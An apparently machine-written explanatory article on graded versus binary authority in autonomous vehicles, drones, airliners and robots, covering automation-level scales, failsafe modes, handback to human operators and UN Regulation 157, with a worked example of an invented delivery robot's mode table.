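# Graded and binary authority in autonomous systems: designing and judging degraded operating modes

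## What graded and binary authority mean

Graded and binary authority are two ways to set how much an autonomous system may do by itself when conditions worsen. Authority here means the right to decide on an action and carry it out without anyone else's approval. Under binary authority, the system has either full control of its task or none. Graded authority adds levels in between, so the system can give up control in steps or continuously as its situation gets worse. The choice arises for aircraft, drones, cars and robots, and more recently for software agents that run commands on other people's computers.

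A commentary on driving standards by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives the example of a driverless car that hits a deer. The impact knocks out some sensors, and the car can no longer detect whether the path from its lane to the shoulder is clear. In a binary design, the automation disengages. If somebody is behind the wheel, she must take over all the driving at once, at speed and perhaps while distracted. If nobody is, the car stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help.

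A graded design could first slow the car to a speed its remaining sensors can support. It could then send images from its working cameras to a remote operator, who approves or refuses a path to the shoulder, and stop in the lane only if no answer comes. This car has a better chance of getting out of traffic, but it depends on a correct estimate of what its damaged sensors can still do, a radio link, and an operator who understands that the car is waiting for her answer.

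Each state the graded car passes through is an operating mode, a named state that fixes what the system may do and who decides. A handback is the transfer of control from the machine to a person. Authority differs from ability. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* draws this distinction for spacecraft. Just after the collision, the car has as much authority as before but much less ability, and a sound design quickly reduces its authority to match.

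### The scales in use

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. It ranks the ways of dividing a decision between person and computer on ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and the person learns less and less about it, until at level 10 the computer ignores the person.

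The machine acquires authority, as defined above, between levels 5 and 6. If the supervisor is silent, a level 6 machine goes ahead with the action, whereas a level 5 machine does nothing. Anyone judging a supervised mode should find out early whether the machine acts on silence, because the supervisor may be distracted or the radio link broken.

A single number per system is crude, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and allowed each its own level. After the deer strike, the car might still gather images and work the brakes automatically while a person makes the decision. Bajwa's table for space missions similarly sets out levels from 0 to 10 for each of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Bajwa warns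 that picking levels separately for each function can produce a lopsided system.

A designer can use these scales to state what a mode permits, but should not infer from a level number how well people will perform at that level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems.

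The common reference for road vehicles is J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the levels' official names. The operating domain in the table is the set of conditions the makers designed the function for.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who must respond when it fails |
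|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | The driver, who drives throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | The driver, who does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The whole driving task within its operating domain | A person in the car, on request |
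| 4 | High driving automation | The whole driving task within its operating domain | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The whole driving task wherever a human could drive | The system |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here, and SAE International's *J3016* (2016) illustrates it with two cases. In the first, a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It signals its user to take over, and the user steers around the wreckage. In the second, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a system failure and automatically turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

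The six levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2018) classify features by the division of work their makers intended. *J3016* lists among its guiding principles that it should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". The levels are not a sequence of fallback modes that a car in trouble moves through, from 4 to 3 to 2. For example, a Level 4 car without a steering wheel has no Level 2 mode.

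The parked car in the second case has reached what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates an earlier definition, under which this is a condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. A later definition specifies a stable, stopped state. Neither definition settles whether stopping in a live traffic lane qualifies.

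The Stanford commentary proposes two terms to settle it. The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given every constraint, including faults in its own driving system. The expected condition is the one it should reach given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane satisfies both. After the deer strike, the two conditions differ. Stopping in the lane is the best the damaged driving system can do, but the system has failed because the vehicle still rolls and the shoulder is free.

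The commentary argues that Level 4 becomes circular without the distinction. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can manage, then every system that reliably stops somewhere achieves one, and Level 3 disappears as a category. The author concedes that the proposal requires somebody to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on.

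### Three arrangements that share a name

Engineers apply "graded", "adjustable" and "sliding" to at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one need not carry over to the others.

The simplest form of graded authority is a set of discrete steps. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) designed an interface that let one person run two mobile robots in five modes. In the first, fully autonomous mode, a robot wandered and mapped its surroundings without human input. In the second, the operator marked regions to seek or avoid; in the third, she laid out waypoints; and in the fourth, she steered with a joystick. In the fifth, the robot was dormant.

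Goodrich and colleagues compared the modes by what happens when the operator looks away. A joystick-driven robot can be the most effective, but it loses that effectiveness almost at once when the operator neglects it. A robot with waypoints keeps going until they run out. An autonomous robot accomplishes little but can continue indefinitely without attention. These comparisons were design expectations. Sellner, Heger and colleagues noted in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* that no experimental results accompanied them. If the expectations are roughly right, a system that degrades in steps from autonomy to remote driving needs more of the operator's attention at each step, and an operator with several machines may have none to spare.

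Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing, in which a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading, in which they take turns. The main example of continuous sharing in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a steering wheel with a motor that applies a light guiding torque. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can push against it without switching it off. She keeps hold of the wheel throughout, so control never has to be handed back to her.

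The three researchers wrote their article as a debate. Abbink argued for sharing and cited a simulator study in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with the guiding torque stayed in their lane, while every participant who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. De Winter argued for trading. He used a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian and assumed that the automation acts correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and steers into a collision in the rest. He calculated 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies for automation alone, 55 for strong shared guidance and 228 for weak guidance. Even at 75 percent reliability, he argued, automation alone would still perform better than shared guidance.

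Both results can be true because they apply to different machines. De Winter's figure is an average over emergencies in which the automation mostly works. That average no longer describes the car with the ruined sensors, whose reliability could now be far below 75 percent.

In the remaining arrangement, the system loses some functions and keeps others. A driver with adaptive cruise control and a guiding steering wheel trades speed control with the car but shares the steering, and either the cruise control or the steering guidance could fail alone. Similarly, faults can make an airliner's flight control laws drop certain protections while the pilot's controls keep working. Sellner and colleagues used this arrangement in a team of three robots (a crane, a mobile arm and a roving camera) that assembled a square frame from four beams. A remote operator could take over one robot's subtask, or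 only part of it, such as monitoring, while the other robots carried on.

A real design can mix all three. The joystick mode of Goodrich's robots was one of five discrete steps, but within it the robot weighed the operator's steering against its own estimate of collision risk.

### Who may change the level

A ladder also needs a rule for who can change the level. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) distinguish adjustable autonomy, in which only the person changes the level, from adaptive autonomy, in which only the machine does, and mixed initiative, in which either may. Usage varies, however. Sellner and colleagues use "adjustable" and "sliding" autonomy interchangeably, and apply the terms even to a scheme in which the robots request help and the operator may intervene only when asked.

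Each rule for who may switch modes has its own weakness. If only the person can switch, they may be busy or may not notice that something is wrong. If only the machine can, it must detect its own incompetence with sensors and software that may be part of the problem. Under mixed initiative, the two may work against each other, or each may wait for the other to switch. Goodrich and colleagues had already asked that the authority to switch, which is separate from the authority to act, be assigned unambiguously. Emergency braking in cars shows how far these two kinds of authority can diverge, since the driver may control everything until the system overrides her in the last second before impact.

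Hardin and Goodrich compared the three rules in a simulated wilderness search. One supervisor oversaw 200 robotic searchers looking for five missing people, with scattered belongings as clues. In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the rule made no significant difference to the main task of finding people. In the second experiment, with 18 participants, they slowed the searchers and halved their chance of detecting an object. Mixed initiative then gave the highest estimated probability of success, about 57 percent, followed by adjustable autonomy and then adaptive autonomy. Under adjustable autonomy, searchers were idle 18 percent of the time while they waited for orders.

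The changes made human judgement more valuable, as the experimenters acknowledged, and so favoured the two rules that let the supervisor direct the search. The levels in the study were also roles in a search, and none involved a failing machine. The experimenters explained that mixed initiative worked because searchers could make progress without waiting for the supervisor, and this explanation probably does transfer. Sellner and colleagues' results with real robots were compatible with it. Full autonomy was faster than remote control but less reliable. Both of their sliding schemes, only one of which let the operator step in unasked, were nearly as fast as full autonomy and had a lower workload than remote control. Which of the two schemes operators preferred depended on the task and the person.

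### The case for each side

One argument for binary authority is that it leaves fewer mode transitions to design and test. A system with *n* modes has up to *n*(*n* − 1) direct transitions, which is two for an on/off switch, six for three modes and twenty for five. Designers can forbid many of these, but each one that remains needs a trigger, a test and an explanation that the operator will remember. Bajwa reports that spacecraft design teams have lively disputes with each other over mode definitions and transition paths, and that verification can take up to an hour per requirement on a medium-sized mission. Much of the appeal of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor replaces a complex controller with a trusted one, is that there is so little to verify.

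People also have to understand the modes. A person makes a mode error by doing what would be correct in a mode other than the active one. De Winter and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that these errors become more likely as modes multiply and as the system changes them by itself. A graded design usually adds modes and changes them automatically. De Winter and colleagues also cite Sheridan's older objection to keeping people partly involved: human input can be slow and unreliable, which is why operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants stay out of the control loop in some critical situations.

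Defenders of graded authority first point out that a full stop interrupts useful work. Many spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode, a protective state in which normal work ceases. According to Bajwa, NASA's Kepler telescope did this several times because of false alarms from sensor noise. If the only available response is that disruptive, designers have a reason to set a high threshold for it and tolerate some real trouble below that threshold. A milder response can come earlier because a false alarm is less disruptive. Hardin and Goodrich also note that one person can manage many more robots if each can keep working, even in a degraded state, while it waits for her.

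The other argument is that graded authority keeps the operator involved, so that she knows the situation when she has to act. A binary handback gives her full control when she is least prepared. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that automation research traditionally gave each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine, and that intermediate levels were proposed later to keep the operator involved. Petermeijer, the third participant in the driving debate, accepts the argument as plausible but finds little evidence that keeping drivers' hands on the wheel keeps their attention on the road.

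He suggests that the answer depends on the surroundings. Trading control should work well where the environment is structured, the warning comes early and the vehicle can bring itself to safety. He expects sharing control to work better in settings such as city traffic, where the system's limits are hard to define and trouble arrives quickly. This is a hypothesis about driving, and de Winter and colleagues knew of only a few experiments that had compared the two directly.

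## Choosing the operating modes and what each permits

A sound set of modes is based on the functions the system can lose. The designer lists these functions, such as braking or finding the system's position, and for each one the failures that would remove it and the conditions outside the operating domain that would have the same effect. She then groups the failures and conditions into modes, putting two in the same mode if they leave the system able to do the same things and call for the same decision-maker. For each mode, she writes down the condition for entering it, the actions it permits, who decides, how long it may last and how the system can leave it.

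This example uses a wheeled robot that delivers groceries along city pavements at up to 6 km/h. The robot and all its figures are invented. It senses its surroundings with a laser scanner and cameras, gets its position from a satellite receiver, and connects over a mobile data link to an operator who looks after several robots.

| Function | What removes or weakens it | What the robot can still do |
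|---|---|---|
| Detect obstacles at full range | Heavy rain, a dirty scanner window, a dense crowd | Travel slowly, because it needs less room to stop |
| See its surroundings at all | Scanner or camera failure | Stay where it is |
| Find its position | Tall buildings that block the satellite signal, an outdated map | Avoid obstacles, but not choose a route |
| Recognise kerbs and crossings | Roadworks, snow over the kerb, a broken crossing signal | Follow a path that a person approves |
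| Reach the operator | A dead spot in the mobile network | Travel alone, but not get help |
| Brake | Brake or motor fault | Stop with whatever braking remains, and stay there |

The answers in the right-hand column reduce to three candidate modes, in which the robot travels slowly by itself, travels with a person's approval, or stays put. With normal operation included, the four modes are full autonomy, reduced-speed autonomy, supervised control and hold position.

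To list possible failures, Bajwa recommends asking the engineers of each subsystem what could go wrong, rating the likelihood and severity of each scenario, and turning the results into requirements. Not every scenario needs an automatic response. NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn had a rule that no credible single failure should prevent the mission from meeting its objectives, but the project exempted some items with large design margins, such as the propellant tanks. A list of exemptions helps anyone who later judges the design distinguish failures the designers accepted from those they overlooked.

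### Airliners: protections that go one step at a time

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and they can block a command that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. The set of rules they apply is called a control law. Moving down this ladder of modes reduces the computers' authority to override the pilot.

Airbus (2023) says its baseline "normal law" guards against stalling, flying too fast, pitching too steeply, banking too far, overloading the structure and running low on energy (speed and height). According to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, an Airbus A330 will not bank beyond 67 degrees even with the stick hard over, and its computers hold the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down. The table follows SKYbrary's account of what happens below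 normal law.

| Law | What the aircraft loses | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate 1 | Pitch and low-energy protection; automatic stall protection gives way to a nose-down push at low speed and an audible warning | A fault in one elevator or one air-data unit; loss of the flap position sensors |
| Alternate 2 | Bank protection as well, and after some failures high-speed and angle-of-attack protection | Flame-out of both engines; faults in two air-data units or two inertial units |
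| Direct | All protections, automatic trim and the autopilot | Failure of all three primary flight computers or all three inertial units; faults in both elevators |
| Mechanical backup | All electronic control | Temporary loss of all electrical power |

The lower laws need less equipment. In direct law, one working flight control computer is enough to fly the aircraft, and the mechanical backup lets the pilots hold it level with the trim system and rudder pedals while they restart the computers. At each step down, the pilots become responsible for limits that the computers had enforced. In alternate law they must avoid a stall themselves, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do in 2009.

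Airbus and SKYbrary disagree about how much must fail before an aircraft leaves normal law. Airbus states that normal-law protections remain after any single system failure and may be lost only after certain multiple failures. SKYbrary lists some single faults among the triggers for alternate law 1. They may differ partly because SKYbrary describes one aircraft type, while Airbus describes its whole range. The manual for the exact type is therefore the better source for the triggers when judging its operating modes.

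Boeing's 777 has fewer modes, with normal, secondary and direct above its mechanical backup. Its protections make the controls resist more as the aircraft nears a limit, but the pilot can always override them. Secondary mode disables the autopilot and disables or weakens the envelope protections together, so pilots have fewer combinations to remember. SKYbrary does not compare the safety records of the two schemes. Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but those aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. The figure also covers protection in general, not the steps by which it is withdrawn.

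Engineers design these laws before the aircraft flies, and the computers only switch between them. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of RECONFIGURE, a European research project on flight control after faults, describes this as standard practice among European makers of large airliners and as well suited to certification. A designer of a ground robot can easily copy the practice, which makes it possible to test every mode before the robot uses it.

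### Drones: a menu of responses

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots for drones and other small vehicles. Before setting off, users choose how the vehicle should respond to each kind of trouble. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the responses from mildest to most severe: doing nothing, issuing a warning, holding position, returning home, landing on the spot, stopping the motors and terminating the flight. Flight termination turns off all controllers and sets the outputs to preset values that can, for example, release a parachute.

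After most triggers, a PX4 drone holds its position for a set delay. This gives the user time to notice the trouble and choose another mode before the drone flies home or lands. If several triggers occur together, PX4 takes the most severe response. For example, if the user has set the drone to return home when it loses the hand controller and to land when it loses the ground station, a drone that loses both will land. With this rule, the designer doesn't have to write a separate response for every combination of failures.

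Ranking responses by severity does not guarantee that the next one down will be available, because responses differ in what they require. When a drone on an automatic mission loses its position estimate, PX4 tries to return home, which requires a global position and a known home point. If it lacks either, it tries to land, which requires only a local position estimate. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends. Holding position ranks as milder than all of these, yet a drone cannot do it without a valid position estimate.

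A geofence is a virtual boundary around the area where a drone may fly. With a single fence set to flight termination, the response is binary, because the drone flies freely inside and crashes or parachutes down as soon as it crosses. PX4's development version allows an intermediate step, a second fence inside the first with a milder response such as holding position, so that termination follows only if the drone crosses the outer fence too. The gap between the fences must be at least the drone's stopping distance, which is *v*²/2*a* for a multicopter at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a*. At 12 m/s and 3 m/s² that is 24 metres, before any allowance for wind or position error. PX4 does not check that the inner response is the milder one, so a user can set the two the wrong way round by mistake.

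Similarly, ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* lets multicopter users choose between doing nothing, landing, returning home and SmartRTL, in which the vehicle retraces its path. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a copter that loses contact with its ground station can also continue an automatic mission or finish a landing it has already begun. The condition for entering a mode can thus depend on what the vehicle is doing as well as on what has failed. For ground vehicles, ArduPilot replaces landing with holding position, which makes this version the most similar to the grocery robot.

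The two autopilots also specify how a response ends. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* states that if a copter changes mode after losing its radio, ground station or terrain data, or after a battery failsafe, it stays in the new mode until the pilot changes it. PX4 has a more graded rule for faults in satellite positioning. The mission resumes if the fault clears while the drone is holding, but once the drone has begun to return or land, it keeps doing so even if the fault clears.

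### The dependability cage: a remote operator chooses the next mode

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, called a dependability cage, for a self-driving parcel van. The cage continuously calculates a safe zone in front of the van from its speed and steering angle, and registers an obstacle if too many laser-scanner points fall inside the zone. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. An obstacle or an insufficiently sharp image triggers an emergency stop and alerts an operator in a remote control centre.

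The van has four modes. In full autonomous driving, it drives itself. In limited autonomous driving, it drives itself while the operator supervises. In remote manual driving, the operator drives, and in an emergency stop, neither drives. The state diagram allows all twelve transitions between these modes. Either the van or the operator may start three of the transitions, and only the operator may start the other nine. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023), an earlier paper on the cage, already had the rule that only the remote operator selects the next mode after a fail-safe response. The latest version, in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), still returns control to the vehicle only when the operator confirms.

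Suppose a rubbish bin narrows the road and the cage stops the van. The operator looks at the camera pictures and selects limited autonomous driving. According to *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), this mode limits the van's speed, which allows a smaller safe zone, so the van can fit through the gap. Afterwards the van requests full autonomy and the operator grants it. Limited driving lowers the van's speed but lets it pass closer to obstacles. A mode description should state both changes, because a reader who sees only the word "limited" will assume that everything has become more cautious.

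Aniculaesei and colleagues first tested the cage on a one-eighth scale model car on a laboratory track. The model stopped for obstacles in its safe zone and for leaves on its camera. A person playing the postman cleared the lens, and the operator then restored full autonomy. The team then tested a full-sized electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick. Sunlight and the larger volume of scanner data produced false points, which the team filtered out. The vehicle also moved differently from the model, so the team adjusted the safe zone using data from test drives. After these changes, the vehicle detected a static object and a translucent bag over its camera.

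These tests show that the mode changes can work on a real vehicle, but they are weak evidence of reliability because the evaluation was qualitative and reports no rates of missed obstacles or false stops. One result is also hard to interpret. The team drove the vehicle at an object at 5 to 20 m/s and reports that it requested an emergency stop one metre before impact. Even at 5 m/s, stopping within a metre takes a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide on a dry road. Either the request came too late or the team means that the vehicle came to rest a metre short of the object.

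The team also designed the mode logic so that a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, can verify it. The verification assumes negligible delays between the sensors, the vehicle and the control centre. It covers the rules for switching modes, not whether the scanner will detect the bin.

In the scenarios the team tested, the cage's response was binary: it took the van from full autonomy straight to a stop. Authority was graded only during recovery, when the operator could choose an intermediate mode. The team plans to add a direct step from full autonomy to limited driving, so that the van could steer gently around an obstacle under supervision. Until then, the van has to stop fully for every bin in the road, and each stop takes some of the operator's time.

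### The robot's mode table

The grocery robot includes the direct step that the van lacks. *Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* (2020) describes direct remote driving as dangerous and impractical, because the network adds delay and the operator sees too little, but reports that an operator can still give useful guidance. Under supervised control, the grocery robot's operator therefore approves or refuses moves that the robot proposes, and never steers.

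| Mode | Entry condition | Permitted actions | Who decides | Time limit | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | All functions work, conditions are within the operating domain, and the operator has confirmed | Travel at up to 6 km/h; cross roads at mapped crossings | Robot | None | Any lower mode |
| Reduced-speed autonomy | Shorter detection range, or no link to the operator | Travel on pavements at up to 2 km/h; no road crossings | Robot | 10 minutes, then supervised control, or hold position if there is no link | Full autonomy if the operator confirms; either lower mode |
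| Supervised control | Position unknown, path blocked or crossing unreadable, while scanner, cameras, brakes and link all work | One approved move at a time, at up to 2 km/h; the robot still stops for obstacles | Operator; silence means no | 30 seconds per request, then hold position | Reduced-speed autonomy if the operator confirms; hold position |
| Hold position | Scanner, camera or brake failure; an unanswered request; operator's command; any fault missing from this table | No travel; brakes on, lights on, position reports if the link works | Operator or recovery crew | 15 minutes, then the control centre sends a crew | Supervised control if the operator confirms; collection by the crew |

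The robot may switch to a lower mode in the table by itself, but only the operator can switch it to a higher one, one mode at a time. This is a stricter form of the cage's rule, and its drawback is that the operator must confirm a return to full autonomy after every shower. The last entry condition for hold position covers faults that nobody anticipated. Whether standing still is safe depends on where the robot is, and the table does not cover that.

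Four modes allow 4 × 3 = 12 direct transitions. The table permits all six downward transitions and three of the upward ones, and forbids the other three. Adding a mode to a set of *n* creates 2*n* transitions, one in each direction between the new mode and each existing mode. A fifth mode would add eight and a sixth another ten, for a total of 30. A model checker can easily handle 30 transitions, but pavement tests and operator training are expensive.

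A new mode is worth the transitions it adds only if it changes what the system may do or who decides. A crowd mode would change neither, because in a crowd the robot would travel slowly and decide for itself, as it already does in heavy rain under reduced-speed autonomy. A return-to-depot mode, which drones have, would change the robot's destination but not its authority, so returning to the depot belongs in the robot's list of tasks.

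### Common design errors

Some designs contain two modes that look the same from the ground. A PX4 drone hovering in place may be on hold because its user commanded it, or it may be counting down to a return or a landing after a failure. During the countdown, moving the control sticks does not override the failsafe response. PX4 normally announces a failsafe with a notification, but one setting omits the notification when a drone loses its hand controller. This setting is meant for cases such as one ground station with several drones, where the user expects the drone to hold. The missing notification matters less in this case because the drone simply stays on hold.

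The grocery robot has the same weakness, since it moves at 2 km/h in both reduced-speed autonomy and supervised control. An operator who confuses the two may expect the robot to wait for her approval when it is about to move. Her screen should show who decides next with more than a small label, for example by displaying the proposed path and an approval button only in supervised control. Modes that feel alike do less harm if the person has to do the same job in both. According to SKYbrary, the 777 handles very similarly in secondary and direct mode, but the pilot flies by hand without the autopilot in both.

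Another error is a lower mode that depends on the part that has failed. Although a person can often cope where software cannot, switching the grocery robot to supervised control does not solve a camera failure, because the operator sees through the same cameras. Aniculaesei and colleagues avoid this error by having the operator ask somebody nearby to remove leaves that cover the van's lens. To find such errors, the designer can list the functions each mode needs and check that no failure leads to a mode that needs the failed function.

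The trigger may have the same dependence. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. Estimating the remaining time may require the battery's capacity, which the user has to enter. Without an estimate, this trigger never fires and PX4 gives no warning, although a simpler trigger based on the battery level still works. An entry condition is safer if it treats a missing value as a failure.

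Some modes deliberately have no exit. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* warns that an aircraft cannot be recovered once it begins a flight termination, a setting meant for cases where a crash is better than an uncontrolled flight. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes stopping the motors as dangerous and best avoided in most cases. Modes that lack an exit by accident are more common in ground vehicles. For example, a robot loses its link, holds position, and can leave that mode only on a command sent over the link. *Autonomous Last-mile Delivery Vehicles in Complex Traffic Environments* addresses a related gap by having the remote platform alert the police if the engineer who should be monitoring is absent. The grocery robot's control centre sends a crew after 15 minutes even if it has heard nothing, and the crew starts from the robot's last reported position.

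## Choosing what the system does when it stops

The grocery robot does little harm if it stops on an empty pavement, but it could cause a crash if it stops in the middle of a road. The designer therefore has to choose a stopped state for each place and task, and allow for how long the stop will last.

A car that stops in a motorway lane gives the drivers behind it only seconds to react. The hard shoulder is safer, but some roads have none, and the car may have to cross traffic to reach it. In the examples from *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner may halt immediately. A stop that is tolerable for one car can block streets when many cars stop at the same time, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during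 a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

A hovering drone uses up its battery. Suppose it has 12 minutes of flight left, is 7 minutes from home and must keep 2 minutes in reserve. It can hover for at most 3 minutes before it must head home to keep that reserve. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. It can stay near one place by flying in circles, but this takes fuel and open airspace, and it still has to land somewhere.

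*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, says that no response is safe in every situation and that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed leaves the patient hanging, and would do better to lower the patient first. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives.

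### Comparing four responses, halfway across a road

For each place and task, the designer can compare four responses: carrying on, stopping at once, moving to a better place before stopping, and handing over to a person. She needs to know which functions each response requires, whom it could hurt on the way, and how long the machine will then be exposed. If the possible harms are about equally severe, a rough estimate of the probability of harm is *m* + *rt*, where *m* is the probability of harm during the manoeuvre, *r* is the risk per minute where the machine ends up, and *t* is the number of minutes it stays there. If the harms differ in severity, she weights each term by severity.

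Suppose the grocery robot is crossing a road 8 metres wide when its laser scanner fails. The robot is 1 metre long and its front is 4 metres from the far kerb, so it must travel 5 metres to clear the road. Its cameras, motor, brakes and data link still work.

| Response | Time left in the road | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the delivery at 6 km/h | 3 seconds | Hitting somebody later, on the pavement, without a scanner |
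| Stop at once | At least 15 minutes | A driver who does not see the robot, or who swerves around it |
| Clear the road at 2 km/h, then stop | 9 seconds | Hitting somebody on the way to the kerb |
| Wait for the operator's instructions | Up to 30 seconds, plus the time for whatever she chooses | Standing in traffic while she works out what has happened |

The mode table in the previous section sends the robot straight to hold position, and the control centre sends a crew only after 15 minutes. The robot would therefore be in the road for at least 100 times as long as the 9 seconds it needs to drive to the kerb. Suppose that one vehicle a minute uses its lane and that one driver in 1,000 fails to avoid a stationary robot. The probability of a collision is then about 1.5 percent over 15 minutes and 0.015 percent over 9 seconds. Driving to the kerb adds the risk that the robot hits somebody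 because its scanner is out, but it is still the better choice if the probability of that is below about 1.5 percent.

These traffic figures are invented, and a designer would have to measure her own. The robot can probably use its cameras to cross 5 metres safely when the crossing is empty. It may not be able to do so in a crowd, although a bump at 2 km/h is likely to do less harm than a car that swerves.

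Asking the operator first makes sense if the far kerb is blocked. Otherwise the robot should get off the road and call her from the pavement. If it can see behind itself, it could also reverse to the near kerb, which would take about 7 seconds.

Two other failures need a different response. If the motor has failed, the robot cannot leave, so the control centre should send a crew immediately instead of waiting 15 minutes. If the robot has touched something, it should stay where it is until a person has checked, because somebody may be under it.

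The entry condition for hold position can require the robot to leave the road first, at up to 2 km/h, provided that its cameras, motor and brakes work and it has touched nothing. This rule adds no modes or transitions, but it lets the robot move without a scanner, which the mode table otherwise forbids, so it needs its own tests. The robot can also avoid some of these cases by waiting to cross until it sees room for itself on the far pavement.

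### UN Regulation 157: a prescribed sequence

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself while the driver does something else. It applies to motorway-type roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system may drive at up to 60 km/h, or up to 130 km/h if it can also change lanes while coming to a stop, which gives the car better places to stop.

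The sequence begins with a transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unexpected event, such as roadworks, and immediately if a failure stops it from meeting the requirements. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds.

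| Time | What the system does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| Start of the demand | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off entertainment on the car's displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, turns on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming for no more than 4.0 m/s² |
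| Usually at least 3 seconds into the manoeuvre | Changes lanes, if it can and if doing so lowers the risk |
| Standstill | Switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on and does not move again without manual input |

The driver can end the sequence by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also ends it if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. Once off, the system must not automatically switch to a lesser function that continues to steer or control the speed, except for a corrective steering function that gradually fades out. The United Nations sequence is graded until the driver responds, and then control passes to the driver almost all at once.

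If the car holds a motorway speed of 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds, it covers 361 metres. Braking at 4.0 m/s² takes another 163 metres (*v*²/2*a*, with *v* = 36.1 m/s), so the car stops after 524 metres and about 19 seconds. From 60 km/h, the total is 201 metres. The system is allowed to slow down during the demand, which shortens these distances, but it is normally not allowed to stop.

A car that has lost something essential cannot always drive that far. After a severe failure of the lane-keeping system or the vehicle, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start immediately and use harder braking. If a collision is imminent, the system performs a separate emergency manoeuvre with up to full braking.

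The United Nations rules also limit the extra risk that a car may impose on others to reach a better place to stop. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s². During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system must aim to keep that braking at or below 3.7 m/s².

The regulation requires the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances" rather than a fixed stopping place, and its examples range from the hard shoulder to the car's own lane. A car that is limited to 60 km/h and cannot change lanes therefore complies if it stops where it is in the queue. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises four supplements to this version up to 2025 and mentions no change to the 10-second or 4.0 m/s² figures.

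### The newer regulation leaves the stop to the manufacturer

Regulation 157 covers one function with a driver in the seat. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules require the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

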